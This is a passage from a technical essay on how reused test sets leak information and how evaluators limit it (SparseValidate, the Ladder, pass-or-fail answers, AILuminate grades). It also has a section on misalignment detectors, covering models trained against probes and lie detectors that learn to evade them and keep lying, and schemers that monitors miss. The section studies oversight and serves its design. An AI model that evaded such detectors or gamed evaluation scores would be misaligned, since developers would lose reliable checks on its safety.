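Whitehill could not probe seven images at once because some of the possible losses were too close together. Kaggle did not accept probabilities below a tiny floor, which limited how much any one item could contribute to the loss. Whitehill proves that such a floor limits the number of items an attacker can probe per query, so an evaluator who must report log-loss can raise the floor to reduce that number. If the evaluator reports accuracy instead, an attacker cannot adjust how much each item contributes, because each counts for either 0 or 1.

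Exact accuracy counts still allow complete recovery, but it takes more queries. The task resembles the board game Mastermind, where a player works out a hidden row of colours from the number of correct positions in each guess. Feldman and colleagues trace the yes-or-no version to a problem that H. S. Shapiro posed in 1960. Three years later, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that the number of counts needed to recover n labels grows only as n/log n. For 2,000 labels, the count from a random list of guesses carries about 6.5 bits, so recovery takes at least 300 random lists, compared with about 2,000 queries for item-by-item probing. Here the extra digits matter because the attacker solves for all the labels together instead of voting on each one.

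A handful of scores may be enough to reveal the labels of a very small holdout set. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a challenge that scored submissions by the number of correct predictions on 14 hidden validation cases. It lists every arrangement of labels consistent with the 17 recorded scores, and there are only two. The 14 yes-or-no labels amount to 14 bits, and each score had 15 possible values.

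### Tests with many possible answers

Overfitting is harder when each item has many possible answers. With m classes, random guesses are right on about one item in m, and their score varies less by chance, so an attacker has less chance variation to exploit. Feldman and colleagues used the description-length argument to show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap after k exact scores is at most of order √(k/(mn)) while k is below n/m, and of order k/n for larger k. Their efficient attack produced a gap smaller than the first limit by a factor of √m.

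*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) closed the difference with a simple method. With one query, the attacker predicts class 1 for every item. If the score is at least 1/m, the attacker stays with class 1, and otherwise switches to class 2. With more queries, the attacker splits the items into groups and does the same for each group. For k up to about n/2m, this yields a gap of at least ⅛·√(k/(mn)), so the number of queries needed for a given gap grows in proportion to the number of classes. The attacker chooses all the queries in advance, so a rule against adapting submissions to earlier scores would not stop the attack.

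How much a developer can inflate a test score through repeated queries depends on how many answers seem plausible to them, which may be far fewer than the number of classes. Feldman and colleagues attacked the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, starting from a standard model with 75.1% accuracy. When they used the model's predictions as prior knowledge, 5,200 queries raised its score by only 0.42 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 images where the model was least confident increased the gain to 1.44 points. Choosing only between the model's top two guesses on those images increased it to 3.0 points, because each image was then almost a yes-or-no question.

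Repeated scoring can leak information even on benchmarks with open-ended answers. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls repeated score reporting on a fixed test set a "slow information leak" and cites the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, whose organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Each ARC answer is a whole grid of coloured cells, so random guesses would almost never be correct. But a system that has narrowed a task down to two candidate grids needs only one more informative score to choose between them.

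Safety tests often lack this protection. For example, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones has only two possible labels for each prompt.

### Grades in the AILuminate benchmark

Grades are scores rounded to a few wide, usually unequal steps. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat models, uses five grades. It covers 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Its developer, the AI benchmarking nonprofit MLCommons, keeps 12,000 prompts per language private for the official test and publishes another 12,000 for practice.

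| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate is the worse score of the two best-performing openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single overall grade is meant to help nontechnical users make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release or buy a system. It does not present the grade as a way to limit leakage, for which MLCommons relies on other measures. Developers receive only the final grade report from an official test, with no log of the prompts their system failed (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). MLCommons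 also keeps the model that judges the responses confidential, because a developer could otherwise use it as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system.

Even so, the grades are coarse enough to hide most of the sampling noise. If the reference system violates on 2% of prompts, the Good band runs from 1% to 3%. The standard error of a 2% rate on 12,000 prompts is 0.13 points, so the band is about 16 standard errors wide. A system in the middle of the band would therefore get the same grade on nearly any sample of prompts.

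Two systems can both be graded Good even though one violates almost three times as often as the other. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists both Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct as Good, and the overall grade doesn't show which is safer. Grades also make it harder to compare systems over time. As the open models improve, the reference rate should fall, so a system could drop a grade even if its violation rate stayed the same.

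Grades for single hazards are much noisier, because each rests on only 1,000 prompts, so a rate of 0.1% means one violating response. A system with a true rate of 0.3%, three times the goal, would produce at most one violation in about a fifth of draws and earn an Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues found that mistakes by the judging model are the largest source of error, ahead of sampling, and that the resulting error band can span several grades. Much of this error affects the reference system in the same direction, which reduces its effect on the relative grades.

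A five-step grade carries at most 2.3 bits of information, compared with 13.6 for an exact score on 12,000 prompts. But the official report also grades each of the 12 hazards, and all 13 grades together can carry up to 30 bits, more than twice as many as the exact overall score. The practice set therefore probably protects the hidden prompts more than the coarse scale does, because developers can do their repeated testing on it instead. MLCommons also offers to help developers find out why their official grade differs considerably from their practice grade, and anything it tells them about the hidden prompts adds to what the grades reveal.

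## Answering only pass or fail

The coarsest useful scale has two grades, pass and fail. Limiting each answer to one bit is weak protection on its own, since the boosting attack needs only one bit per answer. The protection is much stronger when one of the two answers is rare.

A pass-or-fail answer gives one bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely but, as calculated earlier, only 0.29 bits on average when one of them has a 5% chance. Suppose a model passes if it commits at most 100 violations on the 2,000 prompts, a rate of 5%. A model with a true rate of 5% passes on 53% of draws of the prompts, so its answer gives almost one bit. A model with a true rate of about 5.9% passes on 5% of draws, so its answer gives 0.29 bits on average. At 7%, a model passes on fewer than one draw in 5,000, and a thousand answers about such models would give only about two bits in total.

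Developers often submit models close to the mark, however, so the evaluator needs a rule that limits leakage whatever they submit.

### SparseValidate

The SparseValidate procedure of Dwork and colleagues makes one answer rare by capping it.

1. Before the first query, the evaluator decides which answer to treat as the rare one and fixes two budgets: m for all queries and B for rare answers.
2. The developer submits a yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a certain model meets the pass mark.
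3. The evaluator works out the answer on the holdout and reports it.
4. The evaluator stops after m queries or B rare answers, whichever comes first.

In the original version, the developer has already measured something on the training data and asks whether the result holds on the holdout set. It usually does if the developer seldom overfits, so the rare answer is a failed validation. In a safety test that most candidates fail, the rare answer is a pass.

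With these budgets, there are at most about mᴮ transcripts. For 100 queries and five passes, this formula gives 33 bits and a margin of 8.2 points, compared with 7.4 points from the exact count used earlier.

The theorem applies the union bound over transcripts to rare answers that are misleading. If any question fixed in advance has probability at most β of getting such an answer, a question chosen after earlier answers has probability at most mᴮβ. For example, by the binomial bound, a model with a true violation rate of 9% has at most one chance in nine billion of meeting the 5% mark. If the developer arrived at that model through 100 earlier answers, at most five of them passes, the chance is still at most 0.9%. For a true rate of 8%, the same calculation gives a bound above 100%, which offers no protection.

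Dwork and colleagues also give a rule for choosing B. Multiplying Hoeffding's bound for a tolerance τ, 2·exp(−2τ²n), by mᴮ, which equals exp(B·ln m), leaves a probability of at most 2·exp(−τ²n) as long as

B ≤ τ²n / ln m

The rare answers can therefore use up half of the exponent. With 2,000 prompts and 100 queries, B can be four if the tolerance is ten points, but only one if it is five. The total number of queries matters far less. At a tolerance of ten points, going from 100 queries to 10,000 only halves B, from four rare answers to two.

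The proof depends only on the number of possible transcripts, so the developer could ask about more than an average score. For example, the developer could ask whether the worst response in the holdout exceeds some level of harm, or whether a statistical model fitted to the holdout resembles one fitted to the training data. Such questions are hard to answer with methods that add noise, because one item can change the answer.

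### Setting the pass mark

Suppose a company requires a true violation rate of at most 5% and also sets the pass mark at 5%. A model with a true rate of 5.5% is unacceptable, but it passes 18% of the time. If a developer submits ten variants at 5.5% with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 86%, even if the developer makes no use of earlier answers.

The evaluator can set the pass mark below the requirement as a safety margin, or limit resubmissions. The table compares a developer whose variants all have a true rate of 5.5% with one whose variants all have a true rate of 4%. Errors are again independent.

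| Pass mark | 5.5% developer gets a pass: 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 4% developer gets no pass: 1 try | 3 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 44% | 86% | 1.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 23% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 47% | 10% |

Lowering the mark by half a point, about one standard error, cuts wrong passes on a single try from 18% to 2.5%, but then one acceptable model in eight fails. Limiting the number of tries also reduces wrong passes and increases wrong failures. Under these assumptions, a mark of 4% with three tries produces fewer wrong passes and fewer wrong failures than a mark of 4.5% with one.

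That comparison makes resubmission look more effective than it is, because the errors of real variants are correlated and a second try often repeats the first result, whether right or wrong. The table also leaves out whatever the developer learns from the answers. If the developer has already received 100 answers, with at most five passes, the evaluator would have to set the pass mark at 42 violations, or 2.1%, to be 95% sure that a pass means a true rate below 5%, whatever strategy the developer followed. With no earlier answers, a mark of 74 violations, or 3.7%, would be enough.

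The best pass mark also depends on how well the evaluator expects the models to score. A mark in the middle of the likely range makes nearly every answer informative. Otherwise, the evaluator should cap how many times it gives the rarer answer, which is a pass if most models score far below the mark and a failure if most score far above it.

The requirement should depend on the harm at stake, so the evaluator cannot change it just to make answers predictable. But the evaluator can make answers more predictable by giving developers a separate practice set and asking them to submit only models that clear the mark comfortably on it. A model with a true rate of 4% passes a 5% mark 99% of the time, so the pass-or-fail answer carries only about 0.09 bits. A cap on failures also discourages developers from submitting borderline models, but once the cap is reached, even a repaired model needs a new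 set of prompts.

### What the developer no longer learns

Two models that pass might have violation rates of 0.5% and 4.9%, and a buyer who sees only the passes can't rank them. A model that fails might have missed the threshold by one prompt or by 500. Its developer can't tell whether the model needs a small patch or a new training run, or which kinds of prompts caused the failure.

Pass-or-fail answers slow repairs. Suppose a change lowers a model's true violation rate from 8% to 6%. Exact scores on 2,000 prompts would usually show the improvement, since two percentage points is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference between two independent scores. If the developer sees only pass or fail, with a pass mark of 5%, both versions will fail about 97% of the time, and the developer may discard a useful change. If the model is already in use, its users will encounter the fault for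 longer.

The evaluator can return a little of this detail with few extra bits by attaching it only to the rare answers, as in a version of SparseValidate that Dwork and colleagues describe. Reporting a whole-percentage score with each of at most five passes adds about 33 bits to the 26 for their positions, which widens the margin from 7.4 points to 10.6. Dwork and colleagues suggest that using a separate dataset to estimate scores will often be more efficient. A practice set serves this purpose and also lets the developer read the failures.

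### Approving updates to medical software

Makers of medical software want to update their models often, but labelled patient data for testing each update are expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), whose authors included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, studies how a regulator could reuse one test set and tell the developer only whether it approves each update.

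The evaluator wants to limit the chance of approving even one unacceptable update in the whole series, for example to 10%. Because each test has two possible answers, a series of T updates branches into a tree of 2ᵀ − 1 tests that the evaluator might have to run, which is 32,767 tests for 15 updates. The standard Bonferroni correction, which applies the union bound to significance tests, divides the 10% equally among them. Each update then has to be significant at a level of about 1 in 330,000, which many real improvements would not reach on a small test set.

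Feng and colleagues recover much of this lost power in three ways.

1. They divide the 10% unequally and give more of it to the tests that are likely to take place. A developer who expects most updates to succeed can put most of it on the branch where they do.
2. When the evaluator approves an update, the share of the 10% assigned to that test moves on to later ones. This is safe because a correct approval has not used up any of the allowed error, and after a wrong one the series already contains the error the procedure was meant to prevent, so further errors no longer count.
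3. They take account of the similarity between versions. Successive models tend to make mistakes on the same patients, so the chance that at least one bad update slips through is smaller than the sum of the separate chances.

For the third step, one of Feng and colleagues' procedures uses the correlations within each run of refusals. In another, the developer starts by writing down an exact plan for future updates, including the data and the method for choosing settings. The evaluator runs the planned models on the test set but keeps the results secret. The closer the real updates stay to the plan, the less correction they need. If the developer followed the plan exactly, Feng and colleagues would expect to correct for a number of tests proportional to T instead of 2ᵀ.

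In their first simulation, the developer started from the best possible model, so no update could improve it. The test set had 100 cases. The developer submitted 50 updates, changing the weights of irrelevant variables and continuing in any direction that the evaluator approved. When the evaluator tested each update at the 10% level with no correction, it approved at least one inferior update in 75% of runs. By the end, the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02. The corrected procedures all kept the risk of a wrong approval within 10%.

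Adaptation and repeated testing both contribute to that 75%. Even if the developer ignored every answer and every update was exactly as good as the original, fifty independent tests at the 10% level would produce at least one wrong approval more than 99% of the time. The simulation therefore shows that an uncorrected pass mark is dangerous, but it does not measure how much of the danger comes from leakage.

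A second simulation measured how many good updates each procedure approved. The developer retrained a model on a growing dataset and could submit up to 15 versions to a test set of 800 cases. The Bonferroni correction approved two on average. Moving unused error to later tests raised this to 4.5, the procedure based on runs of refusals to 5, and the one with a written plan to 5.5. The last approved model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the written plan, compared with 0.75 under Bonferroni. Both procedures revealed one bit per submission, so the gain came entirely from calculating the pass mark better.

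In these simulations, the developer submitted a version only when its estimated chance of approval was above 50%. This rule saves tests, but a result reveals the most information when the chance of approval is even. A threshold of 95% would have made refusals rare, but the developer would have waited longer for each update.

Feng and colleagues also applied the procedures to intensive care records, where a model had to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The test set had 500 admissions, and to pass, an update needed both a better AUC and an average predicted risk within five percentage points of the true rate. The procedures ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

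A regulator can avoid most reuse of test data when new data arrive steadily. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes a cycle in which the manufacturer locks each proposed update, an approval policy evaluates it on the latest monitoring data, and then a new batch of data arrives.

### Misalignment detectors as a final check

So far, the true score has been the right target, and the only problem was estimating it from a finite holdout. Some safety tests have a deeper fault, because a system can pass them on any number of items and still be unsafe. One example is a misalignment detector, which is used to check whether an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It might examine the system's written reasoning or be a probe, a small classifier that takes the system's internal activity as input. Counting bits does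 not bound the error from an unsafe system passing such a test, but how the developer uses the answers still matters.

Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that a detector is useful as a final check even if training against it would ruin it. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce aligned models, and the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass on average. If the developer tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the first to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Getting a model that passes takes 5.6 training runs on average.

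Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the detector. In MacDermott's example, a small adjustment would let any misaligned model that fails pass while staying misaligned. Training will probably make that adjustment, so nearly every model passes and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. The final check is applied only to finished models, so it gives no training signal about how to get past the detector.

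MacDermott accepts that the benefit shrinks if aligned models are rare or detectors are poor. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to 2%. Several detectors with independent errors would help, but a model would have to pass seven of that quality to raise the chance above 50%.

The example also assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently, which a commenter on the essay doubts. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work, so the chance of ending up with an aligned model falls back to 10%. If the first pass comes at the sixth attempt, the odds are 59,049 to 1 that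 the model is misaligned. In this case, limiting resubmissions helps even if the developer learns nothing from the failures.

In practice, developers do learn from them. MacDermott concedes that ordinary validation uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, but considers it much closer to random search than to training by small adjustments. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a detector can also make aligned models more common. By Bayes' rule,

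odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

In MacDermott's example, the ratio in brackets is nine. If training against the detector made it useless, the ratio would fall to one. Even then, training would be the better choice if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. According to the reply, this may be plausible early in training, because a weak model cannot yet fool the test and its values may still be easy to change. A check is also less useful to a company that can afford only one large training run if the only remedy for a failure is to start again.

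Even a final check can favour the models that are hardest to catch. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides models into aligned ones, schemers (models that secretly work against their developers) that the monitor can detect, and schemers that it cannot. If the shares are 40%, 50% and 10%, removing every detectable schemer leaves 80% aligned models and 20% undetectable schemers. The total share of schemers falls from 60% to 20%, but the share of undetectable schemers doubles. A commenter points out that restarting training after each failed check has the same effect when the attempts are independent. In this example, training against the monitor would have to multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by at least 2.25 to avoid increasing the share of undetectable schemers.

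Experiments suggest that training against a detector does not always fail. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models with rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. With a reinforcement learning method that lets the model explore, some models learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. With a method that learns from a fixed set of examples, models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

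*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found a similar split. Models trained against a fixed probe learned to satisfy it completely but still complied with harmful requests. Refitting the probe throughout training reduced harmful compliance and, in a separate experiment, raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. New probes fitted after training still detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before. However, the models trained against harmfulness rarely refused outright and often produced broken text or changed the subject.

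These results make it reasonable to train against some detectors, but the developer still needs others for the final check. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of this research, recommends reserving measures for this check whose errors are unrelated to those of the detectors used in training. Keeping the reserved measures out of training takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes.

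## Reporting only improvements on the best score

The evaluator's pass mark is fixed, but a developer who is still improving a model usually wants to know whether the latest version beats the best one so far. Hardt and Recht use the term "leaderboard principle" for the assumption that researchers care only about this comparison. The Ladder, the release rule that Blum and Hardt introduced in 2015, relies on that assumption. For a test that measures violation rates, the Ladder works as follows.

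1. Before the first submission, the evaluator fixes a step η.
2. The developer submits a model, and the evaluator computes its violation rate on the holdout.
3. If that rate is more than η below the last reported number, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it.
4. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the last reported number.

The table shows an invented run on the 2,000 prompts with a step of one percentage point. The first submission always receives a score.

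| Submission | Rate on the holdout | Rate needed for an update | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | Any | 8% |
| 2 | 7.4% | Below 7% | 8% |
| 3 | 6.8% | Below 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 11.0% | Below 6% | 7% |
| 5 | 5.4% | Below 6% | 5% |
| 6 | 4.6% | Below 4% | 5% |

The developer never learns that the fourth model was much worse than the third, or that the sixth was better than the fifth. Because the evaluator compares each new rate with a rounded number, the improvement needed for an update varies between half a step and one and a half steps. The sixth model would have needed a rate 1.4 points below the fifth's to trigger an update.

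Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, points out that rounding alone achieves most of what the margin does. The evaluator can show the best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η, without requiring a margin. In the run above, this would report 7% one submission earlier and change nothing else.

### Leaderboard error

The Ladder gives no estimate for most submissions, so Blum and Hardt judge it by a weaker standard than accuracy on every model. The leaderboard error after k submissions is

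max over t ≤ k of | lowest true rate among submissions 1 to t − number reported after submission t |

The leaderboard's error is small if the reported score has always stayed close to the true score of the best model submitted up to that point. The evaluator can meet this standard without knowing anything about the other models.

Keeping only the best score accurate is much easier than keeping every score accurate. Blum and Hardt cite earlier proofs that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, no computationally efficient procedure can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen systems. Scoring every submission accurately means giving a new number even for a model that is plainly worse than an earlier one, and attackers can combine these numbers. An evaluator who has to be right only about the best model can answer most submissions with a number the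 developer already has, and the hardness proofs do not cover this case.

### Counting the updates

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder works by counting transcripts. They describe any point in the developer's history after at most t submissions as follows:

1. Stating how many submissions the developer has made takes at most log₂(2t) bits.
2. Each update lowers the reported number by at least η. The number stays between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/η + 1 updates.
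3. For each update, the description gives its position, in at most log₂(2t) bits, and the new number, in at most log₂(2/η) bits. Every other answer repeated the previous one and needs no description.
4. The total is at most (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η) bits.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every possible history, as in the earlier proof, then gives

Pr( error after t submissions > ε + η ) ≤ exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1 )

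The error has two parts. The holdout scores can differ from the true ones by ε, and the reported number can be up to one step worse than the best holdout score.

A smaller step reduces the lag but allows more updates, which widens ε. Leaving out constants, ε is about √(log(kn)/(ηn)) after k submissions. The two parts are equal when η³ = log(kn)/n, so the best step and the resulting leaderboard error are both of order

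(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The error bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, so Blum and Hardt do not need to limit submissions. With exact scores, the error can grow as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set.

No release rule can have a leaderboard error below order √(log k / n), even if the developer fixes all the systems in advance. To prove this, Blum and Hardt consider k systems that are all wrong half the time, except one, whose error rate is lower by a small amount ε. To report the best true score accurately, an evaluator must detect this better system, which takes a sample of order log k / ε².

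The difference between a cube root and a square root matters when the evaluator wants precise scores. Ignoring logarithms and constants, Zheng calculates that the Ladder needs 1,000 items for a precision of 10 points and a million for a precision of one point. At the square-root rate, 10,000 items would be enough for one point. Zheng doubts that many competitions could spare a million items, but also notes that the bound may be pessimistic.

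### Few updates matter more than few digits

For 100 submissions and a one-point step, Blum and Hardt's formula gives 1,559 bits, more than the 1,097 bits for 100 exact scores. This is because a one-point step allows about 100 updates, so in the worst case every submission could produce one. The formula becomes useful when submissions greatly outnumber possible updates.

A safety evaluator can achieve this by starting the Ladder at a low number. If the evaluator announces 10% before the first submission and reports nothing new until a model scores below 9%, there can be at most ten updates. The table gives the margins of error, at 95% confidence, for the next model's holdout score after 100 submissions to the 2,000-prompt test.

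| What the evaluator reports | Bits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score for every submission | 1,097 | 43.7 points |
| Exact score, only when it is more than a point below the last record | 64 | 11.0 points |
| The same, rounded to a whole percentage | 45 | 9.4 points |

Limiting the updates removes more than a thousand bits, but rounding the scores at those updates removes only another 19. Each update adds about log₂ t bits for its position, plus the logarithm of the number of values the score could take. Reporting more digits increases only the second term, and only for the few submissions that set a record. After 1,000 submissions, the figures in the last row rise to 78 bits and a margin of 12.0 points. These margins are still wide for a model near 5%, although the binomial interval described earlier would narrow them.

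### A step that adjusts itself

The best step depends on how much submissions differ from each other, which the evaluator may not know in advance. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version without a fixed step. The evaluator compares the new model with the record holder item by item and computes the standard deviation s of the differences. If the new score is better by more than s/√n, the standard error of the average difference, the evaluator updates the record and reports the new score to the nearest 1/n.

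The patch described earlier, which fixed 15 of 2,000 prompts and broke 5, would set a record under this rule because its half-point improvement exceeds the 0.22-point standard error of the difference. For two unrelated models with violation rates near 5%, that standard error is about 0.7 points, so a half-point improvement would not set a record.

The rule corresponds roughly to a paired t-test at a significance level of 0.15, but Blum and Hardt call this use of the test "primarily heuristic". The test assumes that the new model does not depend on the holdout, and the evaluator repeats it many times without correcting for multiple tests. Its normal approximation also requires losses that are not too close to zero. Error rates in prediction contests usually meet this condition, but the violation rates of good chat models may not.

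Zheng found a simple attack on this version of the Ladder. The attacker submits a list of labels that is half "yes" and half "no", then swaps one "yes" with one "no" in each new submission. If both labels were wrong before the swap, the score improves by 2/n. This exceeds the standard error of the difference, which is only about √2/n because all the other labels are identical, so the evaluator reports a new best score and the attacker keeps the swap. At the start, about a quarter of swaps succeed, and each success confirms two hidden labels. The similarity between submissions that makes the attack possible also helps honest developers. A fixed step of one point on 2,000 items would hide any change of two items, unless the score was already within two items of an update.

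### The Ladder under attack

The boosting attack, which combines lucky random guesses by majority vote, does much less damage when the evaluator reports only new best scores. Blum and Hardt ran it against the parameter-free Ladder with 4,000 hidden labels. Since the attacker knows nothing about lists that don't lower the best score, they adapted the attack to keep only those that do. The final list's score was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest of as many random lists as were submitted. After 1,000 lists, that is about 2.6 points, whereas an attacker who saw exact scores could gain about 16.

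The attack receives less feedback over time because each record makes the next one less likely. Among 1,000 independent scores, an average of 7.5 set a record, even if any improvement counts, however small. The number of useful answers therefore grows with log k, and the gain from combining them is at most of order √(log k / n).

An attacker can avoid this slowdown by deliberately starting with a low score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes such an attack on a test where the attacker already knows the answers to some easy items. The attacker gets these wrong at first and corrects a few more in each submission, while guessing at random on the hard items. Every submission then beats the previous best, and its score shows how lucky the guesses were. About 1/η submissions can receive a score this way, and a majority vote over them gains on the order of √(1/(ηn)). When the step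 η is n^(−1/3), this gain is of the same order as the step.

Hardt used this idea to prove that no release rule can have a leaderboard error below order n^(−1/3) if the scores it announces stay within 1/(2√n) of the holdout scores. This bound applies to the parameter-free Ladder and to the textbook Ladder, which announces records unrounded. Hardt also shows that adding random noise to the scores can achieve a better rate. A low starting threshold also limits an attacker, since a developer who begins with a deliberately unsafe model gets no score until its violation rate falls below that threshold.

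The Ladder is more vulnerable to attack when the holdout is small. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) attacked a version that uses a t-test, on simulated data with about 40 leaderboard cases and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. The attacker first submitted a separate model for each feature and noted which one had caused the last update. In each later round, every model included the features already picked plus one of the remaining ones. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the reported mean squared error had fallen to about 0.4, although the expected error on new data was close to 1.

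In this attack, the timing of the updates reveals as much as the scores do. Picking one feature out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so ten rounds can reveal about 100 bits of information on 40 cases. The Ladder's theory offers no protection with so few cases, because its error bound would be too wide to be useful. In a similar experiment on brain-scan data from Alzheimer's research, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found fewer updates and much less overfitting at a significance level of 0.01 than at 0.15 or 0.5.

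A minimum step also reduces false records when almost no information leaks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked HELM Capabilities, a language model benchmark, using its published results. They submitted 32,765 random routers, each of which used a rule fixed in advance to send each prompt to one of two strong models. The evaluator revealed a router's average score only if it set a record, and on average about two routers did. The final submission combined these routers by majority vote. In 56% of trials, it ranked first on the reused items but not on separate held-out items.

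With only about two useful answers, most of this false success must come from picking the luckiest of many thousands of routers. When Allouah and Duchi required a new record to beat all earlier submissions by more than half a point, the share of false winners fell to 8.4%. On another benchmark, HELM Lite, random routers almost never beat the best real model, and the share of false winners was 0.8% even without a required margin.

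### Replaying a Kaggle competition

To check whether the Ladder would disrupt an honest competition, Blum and Hardt used the parameter-free version to recompute the leaderboards of a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The contest had 200 teams, and they could process 1,785 of its 1,830 submissions. Kaggle had used 3,600 of the 12,000 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking.

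The changes in the top ten were small. The submissions in sixth and eighth place swapped in the final ranking, and those in fifth, sixth and seventh changed order on the public leaderboard. Most of the leading submissions had scores too close to tell apart anyway. Blum and Hardt compared the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine, using the items reserved for the final ranking. After a correction for multiple tests, only those in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from it.

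The replay shows that the Ladder would have ranked these submissions in nearly the same way. But the teams had built their models in response to Kaggle's more precise scores, so the replay can't show what they would have submitted under the Ladder. With less feedback, some might have missed useful ideas, and others might have wasted less time on noise. This contest also had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent.

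Reused holdouts often stay reliable, and Blum and Hardt suggest that this may be because researchers react only to clear improvements on the previous best score, even when they see exact scores. Such researchers are in effect following the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi show that this explanation weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, and so several ways to be best.

### One bit per submission

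In Bertran and colleagues' method, the evaluator withholds the score and reports only whether each submission improved on the best so far. An improvement of any size counts, but the evaluator sets limits in advance of T submissions and K improvements, and stops when either limit is reached.

Some evaluators reveal far more than a score. *VERSE* (2026), which proposes a method for automatically improving agent harnesses (the software that turns a language model into an agent), considers a list of the tasks whose outcome changed. If the test has m tasks, this list can reveal m·log₂ 3 bits in each round. For 2,000 prompts, that is 3,170 bits, compared with 11 for an exact score and one for reporting only whether the score improved.

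With one-bit answers, the transcript consists entirely of the positions of the improvements. The first submission always counts as one, because there is nothing to compare it with. By the j-th improvement, the other j − 1 could have occurred at any of the remaining T − 1 positions, so the number of possible histories is at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The evaluator divides the allowed failure probability δ among the K improvements. If δ_j is the share of the j-th, the margin of error for that model is

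ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n )

Bertran and colleagues use 5,000 items, 50 submissions and seven improvements, with a total failure probability of 5% divided equally.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
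| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

All seven margins hold at once with 95% confidence. If the evaluator had given 50 exact scores instead, the margin for the next model would be about 21 points.

Because the margins all hold at once, they can also show that progress was real. If the intervals of two record holders do not overlap, the later model is truly better. With the margins in the table, the seventh record holder would have to beat the first by more than 7.1 points on the holdout for their intervals not to overlap, though the binomial version requires a smaller gap when error rates are low.

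The evaluator can publish the scores and intervals once the developer has finished submitting. Publishing them earlier would give the developer information that the count of histories leaves out. Because the number of improvements is capped, a developer who makes many tiny ones at the start can use up all seven before finding a good model. Also requiring each improvement to reach a minimum size would leave more of the seven for larger gains.

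### Setbacks and small gains that go unreported

When the evaluator reports only new best scores, a model that violates on 20% of prompts gets the same answer as one that narrowly misses the record. This hardly matters in a competition, but a safety team would want to know if its latest change had quadrupled the violation rate. The evaluator can add an alarm for large setbacks and cap the number of alarms, in the same way that SparseValidate caps its rare answers. In the example with a starting number of 10% and rounded scores, allowing up to two alarms in 100 submissions adds 12 bits and widens the margin from 9.4 to 10.5 points.

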